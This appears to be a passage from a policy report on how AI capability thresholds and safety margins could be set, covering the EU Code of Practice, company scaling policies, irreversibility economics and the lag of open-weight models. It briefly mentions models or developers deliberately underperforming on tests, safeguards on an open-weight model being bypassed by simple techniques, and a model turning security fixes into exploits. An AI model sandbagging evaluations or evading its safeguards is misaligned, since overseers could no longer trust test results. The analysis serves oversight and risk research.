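The AI Act also lets the Commission consider how many people use a model. In the Joint Research Centre study *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. Companies that offer access to a model would report monthly user counts, leaving out people who tried it only once or so, and the regulator would add up the counts. The study suggests that reach might start to matter at millions of users.

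Reach, the number of people who use a model, is a good measure of some harms. A slight political bias matters much more in a model with 50 million users than in one with a thousand. But the study itself says that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The user count is also zero until someone releases the model, so a user threshold would not cover the unreleased model that scored 61 percent.

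A trigger based on company size can apply before a model is trained, because officials already know the company's revenue and spending. It can also cover all the company's models, including those it keeps in-house, so the duties already apply when one of them suddenly becomes more capable. But it can miss a small company with a startlingly capable model, as can the tiers in the July FRONTIER Act. A large company might also avoid the duties by moving a project into a smaller company, unless the law counts affiliates together.

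A threshold based on training cost becomes outdated in much the same way as one based on compute. The final version of SB 1047 covered new models only if they took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. By Heim and Koessler's figures, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and would buy twice that about two years later. As chips got cheaper, the bill would have exempted larger and larger models, while better algorithms made each of them more capable.

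| Measure | Available before training ends? | Tracks danger? | Can a developer game it? | At a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, before training starts | Roughly, and less well as algorithms improve | Hard with a fixed method, easier with distillation or more inference | Does not move, but developers above the threshold must already test |
| General test score | Only from unfinished versions | Partly, but misses narrow skills | Yes, by underperforming, at some cost to reputation | Moves if the jump is broad and the tests are not saturated |
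| Dual trigger (general and safety tests) | Only from unfinished versions | Best, if the tests cover the right skill | Yes, and a low danger score costs nothing in reputation | Moves, but no earlier than the danger does |
| Tripwire task | Only from unfinished versions, but cheap to repeat | Well, if the danger depends on the task | Easily, if the developer knows the task | Gives early warning only if the component skills grow gradually |
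| Number of users | No, only after release | Well for bias, poorly for catastrophes | Hard, though some users are difficult to count | Does not move |
| Company size or spending | Yes, before training starts | Poorly | By using a smaller company, unless affiliates count | Does not move, but large companies already have duties |

### What experts want from thresholds

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts from universities, companies, governments and civil society to rate their agreement with 98 statements, and 166 took part (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Ratings ran from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

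| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be risk thresholds | 1.07 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
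| There should be compute thresholds | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted several kinds of threshold, each with its own purpose. They disagreed more about whether to have compute thresholds than about any other statement. Much of the disagreement was between people from the private sector, who averaged −0.17 on using compute to select systems for scrutiny, and everyone else, who averaged 0.79. Companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, which may explain part of the difference, but their staff also know best how much capability now comes from sources other than compute.

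These answers reflect opinion at one moment, just as the first reasoning models were appearing. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable, which some participants doubted.

The experts' preferences conflict. They most valued verification by outsiders, which is one of compute's main advantages over tests, yet they were lukewarm about compute. They also agreed (1.21) that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate. They strongly favoured checking systems before release (1.46) and were much less keen on checking before training (0.46), but a check just before release comes too late to protect against theft.

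## How can a safety margin be built into an AI threshold?

Protections take months to build, so a test just before release comes too late. A safety margin lets the developer start building them while the model is still below the danger point. If capability grows steadily, the developer can calculate the margin it needs from the growth rate, the time between tests, the time needed to build protections and the likely elicitation gap. The EU's Code of Practice requires a margin but doesn't specify its size, and Anthropic removed the numerical margin from its own policy in 2024. When an ability appears within a single step, no margin is large enough, so the developer must already have started work on protections.

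### The Code of Practice, step by step

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models. Companies that don't sign the Code can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

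A company that signs must first write a safety framework, finishing it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The framework divides each serious risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. Tiers are compulsory for weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. At least one tier must be above the level the model has already reached, and the company must outline the protections that each tier would require.

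A developer whose model scores 4 percent on the break-in test could set tiers at 10, 20 and 50 percent. If the next model scores 61 percent, it crosses all three at once. The developer then has to write a higher tier, and a plan for it, after the model already exists.

While it develops a model, the company also runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in advance. A trigger point can be a date, an amount of training compute or a stage of development. It can also be a change in who has access to the model, which tools the model can use or how much computation it spends on each answer. Including these changes lets the tests cover improvements that don't show up in the amount of training compute. The tests can be automatic, but if the results are worrying, the company has to look more closely.

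The full assessment comes before release and must meet a higher standard. The Code treats at least 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks. Testers must be as good at getting results out of the model as the attackers they are worried about, and must try to keep the model from deliberately underperforming.

The company must also forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. METR's (2025) template framework for companies has a separate heading for these forecasts.

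A forecast that only extends past scores would miss a jump like the one in the break-in test. A probability distribution is more useful because the company has to estimate the probability that its next model will depart from the trend.

### The margin in Measure 4.1

When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, Measure 4.1 of the Code requires it to include a safety margin that takes three uncertainties into account:

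- The source of the risk may change, for example because the model improves after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because testers did not bring out everything the model could do. The company should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.
- The protections may fail, because somebody gets around them or switches them off.

The European Commission's text requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no number, formula or minimum. The company must describe its margin in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and list the foreseeable conditions in which its reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office can therefore compare companies' margins and question small ones, but it has no fixed figure to enforce.

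Measure 4.2 adds a duty to act early. A company must take measures if a risk is unacceptable or if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become so, though the Code does not define "soon". It must then strengthen its protections and repeat the assessment before going further. The six months of work on protections could therefore start before any test reaches the danger point, if the company foresees the result.

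The Code also lets a company skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which could exempt a model whose capabilities have jumped in one narrow area. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The Code requires a wide safety margin here too, but no margin will detect the jump if the benchmarks don't test the skill that improved.

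### Calculating the margin

Suppose a developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year, it tests every four months, and protections take six months to build. In the worst case, its models reach the trigger the day after a test. The developer finds out four months later and needs another six months to build the protections. In those ten months, effective compute grows by a factor of 10^(10/12), or about 7. The trigger therefore has to be set at about one-seventh of the effective compute at which the danger begins.

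This assumes that the test measures everything the model can do. If better prompts and tools would make the model perform like one trained with three times as much effective compute, the margin has to be three times as large, or about 20. In general, the margin is

*M* = *E* × *G*^((*T* + *B*)/12)

where *G* is the growth in effective compute per year, *T* is the number of months between tests, *B* is the number of months needed to build protections, and *E* is the elicitation gap. The table adds two further delays to the example.

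| What the margin has to cover | Factor | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Four months until the next test | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Six months to build protections | 3.2 | 7 |
| Elicitation gap | 3 | 20 |
| One month to run the full tests | 1.2 | 25 |
| Three months to repair a protection that attackers have got around | 1.8 | 44 |

If experts put the danger point at 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, a safety margin of 20 gives a trigger of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a margin of 44 gives one of about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

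Multiplying the factors assumes that everything goes wrong at once. This can happen when the problems have a common cause. For example, a new training method may speed up growth, make the old way of testing a model obsolete and defeat protections designed for weaker models. If the problems were unrelated, multiplying the factors would be too cautious.

Testing every month instead of every four months would reduce the margin from 20 to about 11. Building protections in three months instead of six would have the same effect, because both save three months. Having the protections ready in advance would reduce the margin more, to about 6.5, even with tests every four months.

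The growth rate has the largest effect on the margin because growth compounds over the delays. If the pace of progress doubles, effective compute grows a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold, and the factor for ten months of delay rises from 7 to 46. Including the elicitation gap brings the margin to about 140. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in pace, so a margin calculated from 2024 growth could now be far too small.

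All these figures assume that the developer knows where the danger point is. The formula for an unknown danger point gave a factor of about 30 when the possible loss was 100 times the cost. Multiplying that by a margin of 20 for delays and elicitation puts the trigger at one six-hundredth of the central estimate. At tenfold annual growth, developers would pass the trigger almost three years before reaching the estimated danger point.

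### Margins and test intervals in company policies

In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic planned for a sixfold buffer, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to say precisely how large the buffer should be. Instead, it required testers to match the efforts of likely attackers and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results.

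The sixfold buffer was small by the arithmetic above. Anthropic's 2024 policy set comprehensive tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. If a model passed the trigger just after a test, only a factor of 1.5 would remain of the buffer by the next test. At tenfold growth a year, effective compute would grow by that factor in about two months.

The 2024 policy also required a comprehensive test after six months of post-training improvements, up from three. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval made its teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and over developing better methods. At tenfold annual growth, the extra three months raise the necessary margin by a factor of 1.8, so the change helps only if better tests reduce the elicitation gap by at least the same factor.

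Other companies chose different intervals. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it doubles in about three and a half months, quadruples in seven months and grows sixfold in nine.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic decides that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A jump that the company has not recognised therefore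 does not trigger the 30-day deadline.

Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in 2025, sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level. The alert threshold should be low enough that a model does not reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The first row of the table is based on this reasoning, though the framework gives no general figure for the distance between the alert threshold and the critical level.

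OpenAI's April 2025 revision has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. The High level can serve as a warning for the Critical one if enough time passes between models reaching the first and reaching the second.

Anthropic says in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated AI research, with lighter protections. In March 2025, it had dropped a related promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, because it said dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. In July 2025, the EU's Code required signatories to have at least one measurable tier that their model had not reached.

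### When a company cannot rule out danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The protections included filters to block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft.

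Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold or if stronger protections were in place. A model that might be dangerous could therefore be deployed only with those protections. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

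A rule of this kind creates a safety margin without setting a number, because duties begin once the developer can no longer rule out danger. It is most useful when a model approaches the danger point gradually and test results become ambiguous. In the invented history with a jump, the developer could easily have ruled out danger at a score of 4 percent, so the rule would not have required work on protections before the 61 percent score. Anthropic could apply its protections on the day it released Opus 4 only because it had already built them.

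Ruling out danger also gets harder as models reach the top of the available tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and notes that most of the company's autonomy tests were already saturated. The evidence also included a survey asking staff who used the model about the chance that it could do the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. That wording builds in a small margin for elicitation, but the answers are still opinions from the company's own employees.

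The same difficulty affects biology. Anthropic's policy has one threshold for models that help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and a higher one for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model above the lower threshold and below the higher one, "with some uncertainty". In November the company judged that its successor, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

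His doubt is justified, because a model that lacks only the last part of a scarce expert's knowledge is still below the threshold, and a small improvement could put the next model over it. Testing each part of the expertise separately would give a better idea of how close models are to the threshold.

A company can also build a margin into its protections. Anthropic released the model behind Mythos 5.1 to the general public as Claude Fable 5.1, with extra filters on hacking and biology. Because the model was better at hacking than its predecessor, the company chose what it called a "wider safety margin" and set the filters to block some harmless requests as well. This addresses the Code's third uncertainty, that protections may fail. The refusals inconvenience users, but the company can adjust such a margin within days as it learns more, much faster than it could change the trigger for a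 six-month security project.

### Acting on expected results

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can begin to apply before any model has reached it. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, an 81-fold increase.

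On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. Ten weeks earlier, its system card for Mythos 5.1 had described the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends.

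Observing a doubling would have taken longer, because a company needs results from several models to tell a faster trend from one unusually good release. By then, the faster pace would have used up part of the margin. Acting on an expectation also lets a company respond to information that tests don't capture, such as a promising new training method or a planned increase in compute.

But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, so a company that wanted to avoid the duties could lower its own. Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it in April and July 2026, and then judged whether the company had met it. The July revision says the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

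The duties must also work when no existing model has crossed the threshold. Under version 3.4, a significantly redacted risk report needs outside review if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based its November decision on future models, so it could argue that none of its current models is highly capable and that a report on them does not yet need the review. A rule triggered by expected capabilities should therefore state which duties begin immediately and which apply only once a particular model crosses the threshold.

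The Code's forecasts could make such a trigger more precise. Suppose a set of protections costs $10 million, and lacking them when they are needed would cause $200 million of harm. Building them now is worthwhile if the next model has more than a 5 percent chance of passing the danger point. If the developer is certain to need the protections one generation later, building them now only brings the spending forward by six months. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, that costs about $0.5 million, so a chance of just over 0.25 percent justifies building them now.

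A regulator could write such a probability into a rule and require a company to start work when its published forecast exceeds it. The company would still have a reason to forecast low, so the regulator would also need outside estimates and a record of how accurate earlier forecasts were. If nobody has any basis for predicting a jump, even an honest forecast might stay below 5 percent. A threshold of 0.25 percent is more promising, because a company testing a new training method can rarely be 99.75 percent sure of the result.

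### Why a larger margin does not solve the problem

With tenfold growth a year, a margin of 20 should have started the duties in the break-in example about 16 months before the jump, between the tests at months 6 and 12. But neither test's score showed that the danger point was within a factor of 20. A margin of 1,000 would have required the duties to start three years before the jump, when the scores would have been just as uninformative.

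A developer can apply a safety margin only if some measurement shows that its models are getting closer to the danger point. If test scores stay flat until a sudden jump, the developer can instead use effective compute, which rises steadily. But it then needs a separate estimate of the level of effective compute at which the danger begins, which the test was supposed to provide.

Even a correct estimate can become wrong if the training method changes. An improvement made after the main training run would use up the whole margin of 20 if it were at the top of Heim and Koessler's range. This might happen within weeks, when the next scheduled test could be months away.

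If protections must be ready when an ability appears without warning, the duty to build them has to be triggered by something the developer knows beforehand, such as its plan for a large training run. The developer could be required to finish security against theft before the run starts, whatever the last model scored, and to restrict each new model to a small test team until the full assessment is complete. If a model passes several tiers at once, the framework could require the strictest protections it describes until the developer has written a higher tier.

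In the invented history, this would have removed the six months in which the new model had no protections, but the developer would have paid to maintain them through two years and four harmless models. That expense is easier to justify for security, which protects any valuable model, than for filters that turn away legitimate users. The developer can wait until release to turn on the filters, as long as it has built and tested them by then.

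The Code provides only part of a safety margin. For tiers that a model has not reached, it requires companies to describe the protections at a high level but not to implement them. It sets minimum security measures for unreleased models, but it also lets companies introduce security in stages as capabilities increase. This works when capabilities also increase in stages, but when a score jumps from 4 to 61 percent, the new model starts out with the security that the developer chose for its predecessor.

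## What changes when a crossing cannot be undone?

If a model's capabilities jump before its developer has the right protections in place, the harm depends largely on whether anyone can reverse the mistake. The developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights (the model's parameters) other people have copied. Economists worked out in the 1970s that an irreversible choice should pass a stricter test than a reversible one when better information is on the way. This is a reason to set separate triggers before training, internal use, public access and the publication of weights, and to be most cautious before publication.

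### The value of waiting to learn

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth intact. A government that preserves the area can still build there later, but one that builds now can't restore the wilderness, even if it later learns that the area was worth more intact. Preservation therefore has extra value, even to a risk-neutral planner.

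Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often. Economists call the extra value of preservation quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

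Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. If the developer waits, better tests will show whether the model is safe, but a safe release will be worth less because users will have gone without it in the meantime.

| Choice | If safe (80%) | If unsafe (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 | −30 | 2 |
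| Wait, then publish only if safe | 8 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Offer the model on the company's servers now and withdraw it promptly if unsafe | 10 | −5 | 7 |

Publishing now has a positive average value, so an analyst who looked only at averages would approve it. That would be the mistake Henry described, because waiting is worth more than three times as much. But if a quick withdrawal would limit the loss to 5, releasing now is worth 7 and waiting is no longer the better choice.

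Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) separates the value of learning from the net value of waiting. If the developer waited and learned nothing, the average value of publishing would fall from 2 to 0.4, a loss of 1.6 from the delay alone. Learning adds 6, so the net gain from waiting is 4.4.

With these payoffs, waiting is better than publishing the weights if the model has more than about a 6 percent chance of being unsafe. For a model that the company can withdraw, the chance has to be above about 29 percent. If the tests never reject a safe model, they need to catch only 27 percent of unsafe ones to make waiting better than publishing now.

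Some dangers appear only when many people use a model, so longer laboratory testing won't reveal them. If laboratory tests catch half of unsafe models, the value of waiting falls to 3.4. The developer could instead offer the model on its own servers and publish the weights later if nothing goes wrong. If this is worth 9 for a safe model and −5 for an unsafe one, its average value is 6.2. Hosted access serves as a further test, and the developer can still stop it.

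### Regulation can be irreversible too

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, points out that pollution policy involves two irreversible choices. A country that emits too much may do lasting damage, but one that builds expensive control equipment can't get its money back if the danger turns out to be small. The prospect of learning more is a reason both to emit less now and to delay building the equipment.

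The same conflict arises with AI protections. Suppose a set of protections costs 4, which the developer can't recover, and there is a 20 percent chance that its model is dangerous. A regulator could require the protections now or wait six months to find out whether the model is dangerous. If the developer can withdraw the model, a dangerous one does 5 of harm in those six months, and the developer then has to buy the protections anyway. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × (5 + 4) = 1.8, which is less than the 4 spent by acting now. If thieves could copy the weights in those six months and the harm would be 30, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × (30 + 4) = 6.8, and the regulator should act now.

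A developer can reuse security measures for later models, but lost time is harder to recover. In the release example, waiting is no longer worthwhile if the delay reduces the value of a safe release from 10 to less than 2.5.

*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) objects more directly to other economists' argument that the prospect of better information about climate damage is a reason to cut emissions faster now. It shows that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of the conditions under which the standard proof holds. Times Higher Education reported that the Ulphs concluded early cuts would be economically damaging and higher emissions might even be beneficial. Emissions differ from a felled forest because a government that gets bad news can make up for some of them by cutting harder later. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier,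 Jullien and Treich, 2000) likewise finds that the prospect of new knowledge justifies earlier prevention only under certain conditions on people's attitudes to risk.

These objections defeat the claim that uncertainty and irreversibility always favour early action. They are also a good argument against heavy duties on hosted models, whose developers can correct their mistakes. They are much weaker against a delay in publishing weights, because no later effort can make up for publishing a dangerous model.

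### Crossing a climate threshold for a while

Passing a climate tipping point is not necessarily final. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens if warming passes a threshold and then falls again, using deliberately simple models in which warming peaks and then settles at 1.5 °C. A slow element, such as an ice sheet, can survive a short crossing, while a fast one may tip before the temperature comes back down.

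A system past its tipping point has lost its old resting state but takes time to move away from it. In the saddle-node model, the time available to reverse the overshoot is roughly proportional to τ/√*m*, where τ is the system's timescale and *m* is the size of the overshoot. If an overshoot of 0.1 °C leaves 100 years to bring the temperature down, one of 0.4 °C leaves 50 years. For a system that moves ten times faster, the figures are 10 years and 5 years.

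Ritchie's *Navigating rate-induced tipping and overshoots in the climate system* gives the Atlantic circulation as an example of a slow element. It is slow only compared with faster parts of the climate, since it could collapse far more quickly than the Greenland ice sheet.

In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), Peter Cox, one of Ritchie's co-authors, said the result means it is always worth trying to slow and reverse warming. Another scientist, Steven Lade, feared that people would misread it as permission to do nothing for a century. His concern is reasonable, because a system survives an overshoot only if people can reduce the pressure in time, and removing carbon dioxide from the air is slow and expensive.

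A developer can easily withdraw a hosted AI model, but it has to notice the harm first. Suppose the loss of 30 in the release example builds up evenly over a year. Withdrawing the model after two months limits the loss to 5. After a little over three months the loss reaches 8, and the developer would have done better to delay the release. A computer worm that spreads within hours would leave almost no time to respond. If the harm stays hidden for two years, being able to switch the model off in minutes helps little.

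### What a developer can take back

The options that remain depend on who has the model and where it runs.

| Situation | What the developer can still do | What it can't take back |
|---|---|---|
| The model is trained but not in use | Lock it away or delete it | Copies that thieves have already taken |
| Staff use it inside the company | Stop the work | Research results and anything the model did on the network |
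| Customers use it on the company's servers | Add filters, ban users or withdraw the model | Answers that people saved and other models trained on them |
| The company has published the weights | Release a safer version and hope people switch | Every downloaded copy |
| Thieves have the weights | Warn defenders, if it notices the theft | The stolen copy and any copies made from it |

Once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer monitor its use, ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but people who have the weights can often remove this training easily. An emergency halting order wouldn't disable existing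 copies either.

Permanence is also part of what makes open-weight models useful. AISI notes that people can keep their data on their own machines, do safety research that requires the weights, and build on a model that no provider can change or discontinue.

A developer can wait for test results before it publishes a model's weights, but thieves may take the weights before those results arrive. The developer therefore has to decide on security before training produces a model worth stealing.

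Hosted access can also become harder to reverse over time. Once hospitals and banks have built a model into their daily work, withdrawing it also causes harm, so the company may hesitate. A regulator that relies on withdrawal should require a withdrawal plan before the model has many users.

### How much time a hosted release buys

Keeping a dangerous model on its developer's servers protects the public only until someone publishes the weights of a model with the same abilities. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a rough measure of how long a threshold can protect the public.

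*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies, for each major open-weight model, the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched its score on a general index. The best open-weight model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

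Knowledge of new methods spreads at a similar speed. Reasoning models had appeared only in 2024, yet DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model released in January 2025, was 130 days behind by Raschka's measure.

The lag in hacking skills seems to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's hacking index. The leading open-weight model on the index in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

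| Comparison | How far behind the best open-weight model was |
|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days, or 64 when its weights came out |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, most of 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |

The measured lag between open-weight and frontier models depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions but only four to six months on public ones. Public scores may therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

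A six-month project just about fits into the October hacking lag, but it would finish four months late if the lag were 64 days. The most important work in this period is for software makers, hospitals and other likely victims to strengthen their own defences, because filters on a closed model can't stop anyone from using an open-weight model with the same skill.

Anthropic used its lead this way in April 2026, when it gave an early version of Mythos only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, judged that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards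 64 to 100 percent of the time. The early Mythos model was still ahead on Epoch AI's index, at 165.

Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until users receive the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 took Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A regulator that wants to use the lag well should therefore also ask how quickly software makers can deliver fixes.

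Defenders could get more time if companies warned them before release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a company had discovered a dangerous skill three months before release and told defenders then, they would have had about five months instead of the 64-day lag alone.

An average lag is less reliable after a sudden jump. AISI warned in mid-2026 that its estimate could not show whether open-weight models would repeat the leap that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April. Other developers may take longer than usual to catch up if they first have to discover a new method, or less time if they can train on the hosted model's answers.

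### Permanent releases and repairable harm

Even if a release can't be reversed, people may be able to repair much of the damage. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) defends his earlier view that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published the Mythos weights in April. He expected more hacking, but thought it would look like an acceleration of existing trends. GLM-5.3 had by then been public for more than a month, with little visible change.

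A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his view, but says he is nervous about it. He points out that an attack needs several things to go right. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, a hacker also has to get victims to visit a prepared website.

The experience with GLM-5.3 is weak evidence about what would have happened after an accidental publication in April. Defenders had been using Mythos for months by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, and in April they would have had no such head start. But Lambert is right that the kind of harm matters. Software makers can close a hole within days or weeks of learning about it, while protecting a population against a new pathogen can take far longer. In the release example, waiting is no longer the better choice if repairs reduce the loss from publishing an unsafe model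 from 30 to less than 8. That might be true of some hacking skills, but it is much less plausible for help with biological weapons.

Regulators can't rely on the safeguards in open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in one evaluation.

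### A trigger before each step

A rule can account for these differences by setting a trigger before each step that removes some of the developer's options. Each trigger has to use something the developer can measure by then.

| Before | What to measure | What the developer must have ready |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Planned compute and changes in method | Security against theft |
| Internal use | Tests of hacking and AI research skills | A small test team and limits on what the model can reach |
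| Public access | Tests of dangerous skills with good tools and prompts | Filters, monitoring and a plan for withdrawal |
| Publication of weights | The same tests after fine-tuning, and the record of hosted use | Evidence that outsiders could not restore dangerous skills |

The duty before training can be narrow, because the developer can still stop the run or delete the model. Internal use needs its own trigger, even if the company never plans to release the model, because stopping it does not undo the research it has already produced.

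Giving the public access through the company's servers requires less certainty about safety than publishing the model does. The developer should still start with a limited number of users, so that it can find rare behaviours while they affect few people, and admit more users as evidence comes in.

On 23 October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was hosting the model on its servers and had promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Before publishing them, the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Twelve days of hosted use may reveal obvious faults, but not harm that takes months to appear. Fine-tuning might also restore the model's ability to write exploits, so a regulator should have independent testers try this before the company publishes the weights.

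The formula for an unknown danger point gives a rough idea of how far apart the triggers should be. Suppose the possible loss from publishing a model's weights is 100 times the cost of covering one more power of ten of compute, and the possible loss from a hosted model, which the company can withdraw, is a sixth as large. Under the normal belief, the best triggers are 10^25.0 FLOP for publication and 10^25.4 FLOP for hosted access, a factor of about two apart. Under the fat-tailed belief, they are 10^24.1 and 10^25.1 FLOP, a factor of ten apart.

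The case for holding back weights also depends on what other developers have already published. If anyone can download an equally capable model with no working safeguards, delaying release prevents little additional harm. The regulator should therefore compare each new model with the best open-weight one, skill by skill, since a model that is ordinary at hacking could still be the first to give useful help with a pathogen.

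## Should rules limit the pace of capability growth as well as its level?

Some systems tip because conditions change faster than they can adjust, even though they would survive the same change if it came slowly. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues described this mechanism, now called rate-induced tipping, in *Tipping points in open systems* (2012). A limit on level may not protect such a system, because there may be no dangerous level to stay below. In 2026, AI researchers, company leaders and members of Congress proposed limits on how fast AI capabilities may grow, in addition to triggers at particular levels.

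### Peat soil and the speed of warming

Microbes in peat soil give off heat as they break down dead plants, and they work faster in warmer soil. In a simple model, at any steady air temperature, the soil settles into a state where the microbes use up carbon as fast as new plants supply it. The microbes then give off the same heat in a warm climate as in a cold one, so no air temperature is dangerous in itself.

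Suppose soil microbes work twice as fast for each 10 °C of warming, and their heat keeps the soil 6 °C warmer than the air (the figures are invented). If the air warms by 10 °C over a thousand years, the soil's stock of carbon gradually falls by half, and the soil stays about 6 °C warmer than the air. If the air warms by 10 °C in a few years, the stock has no time to shrink. The microbes give off twice as much heat, which makes them work faster still, and the soil keeps heating up until they have used up much of the carbon. Scientists call this the "compost bomb". With these figures, a sudden warming of a little over 4 °C is enough to set it off.

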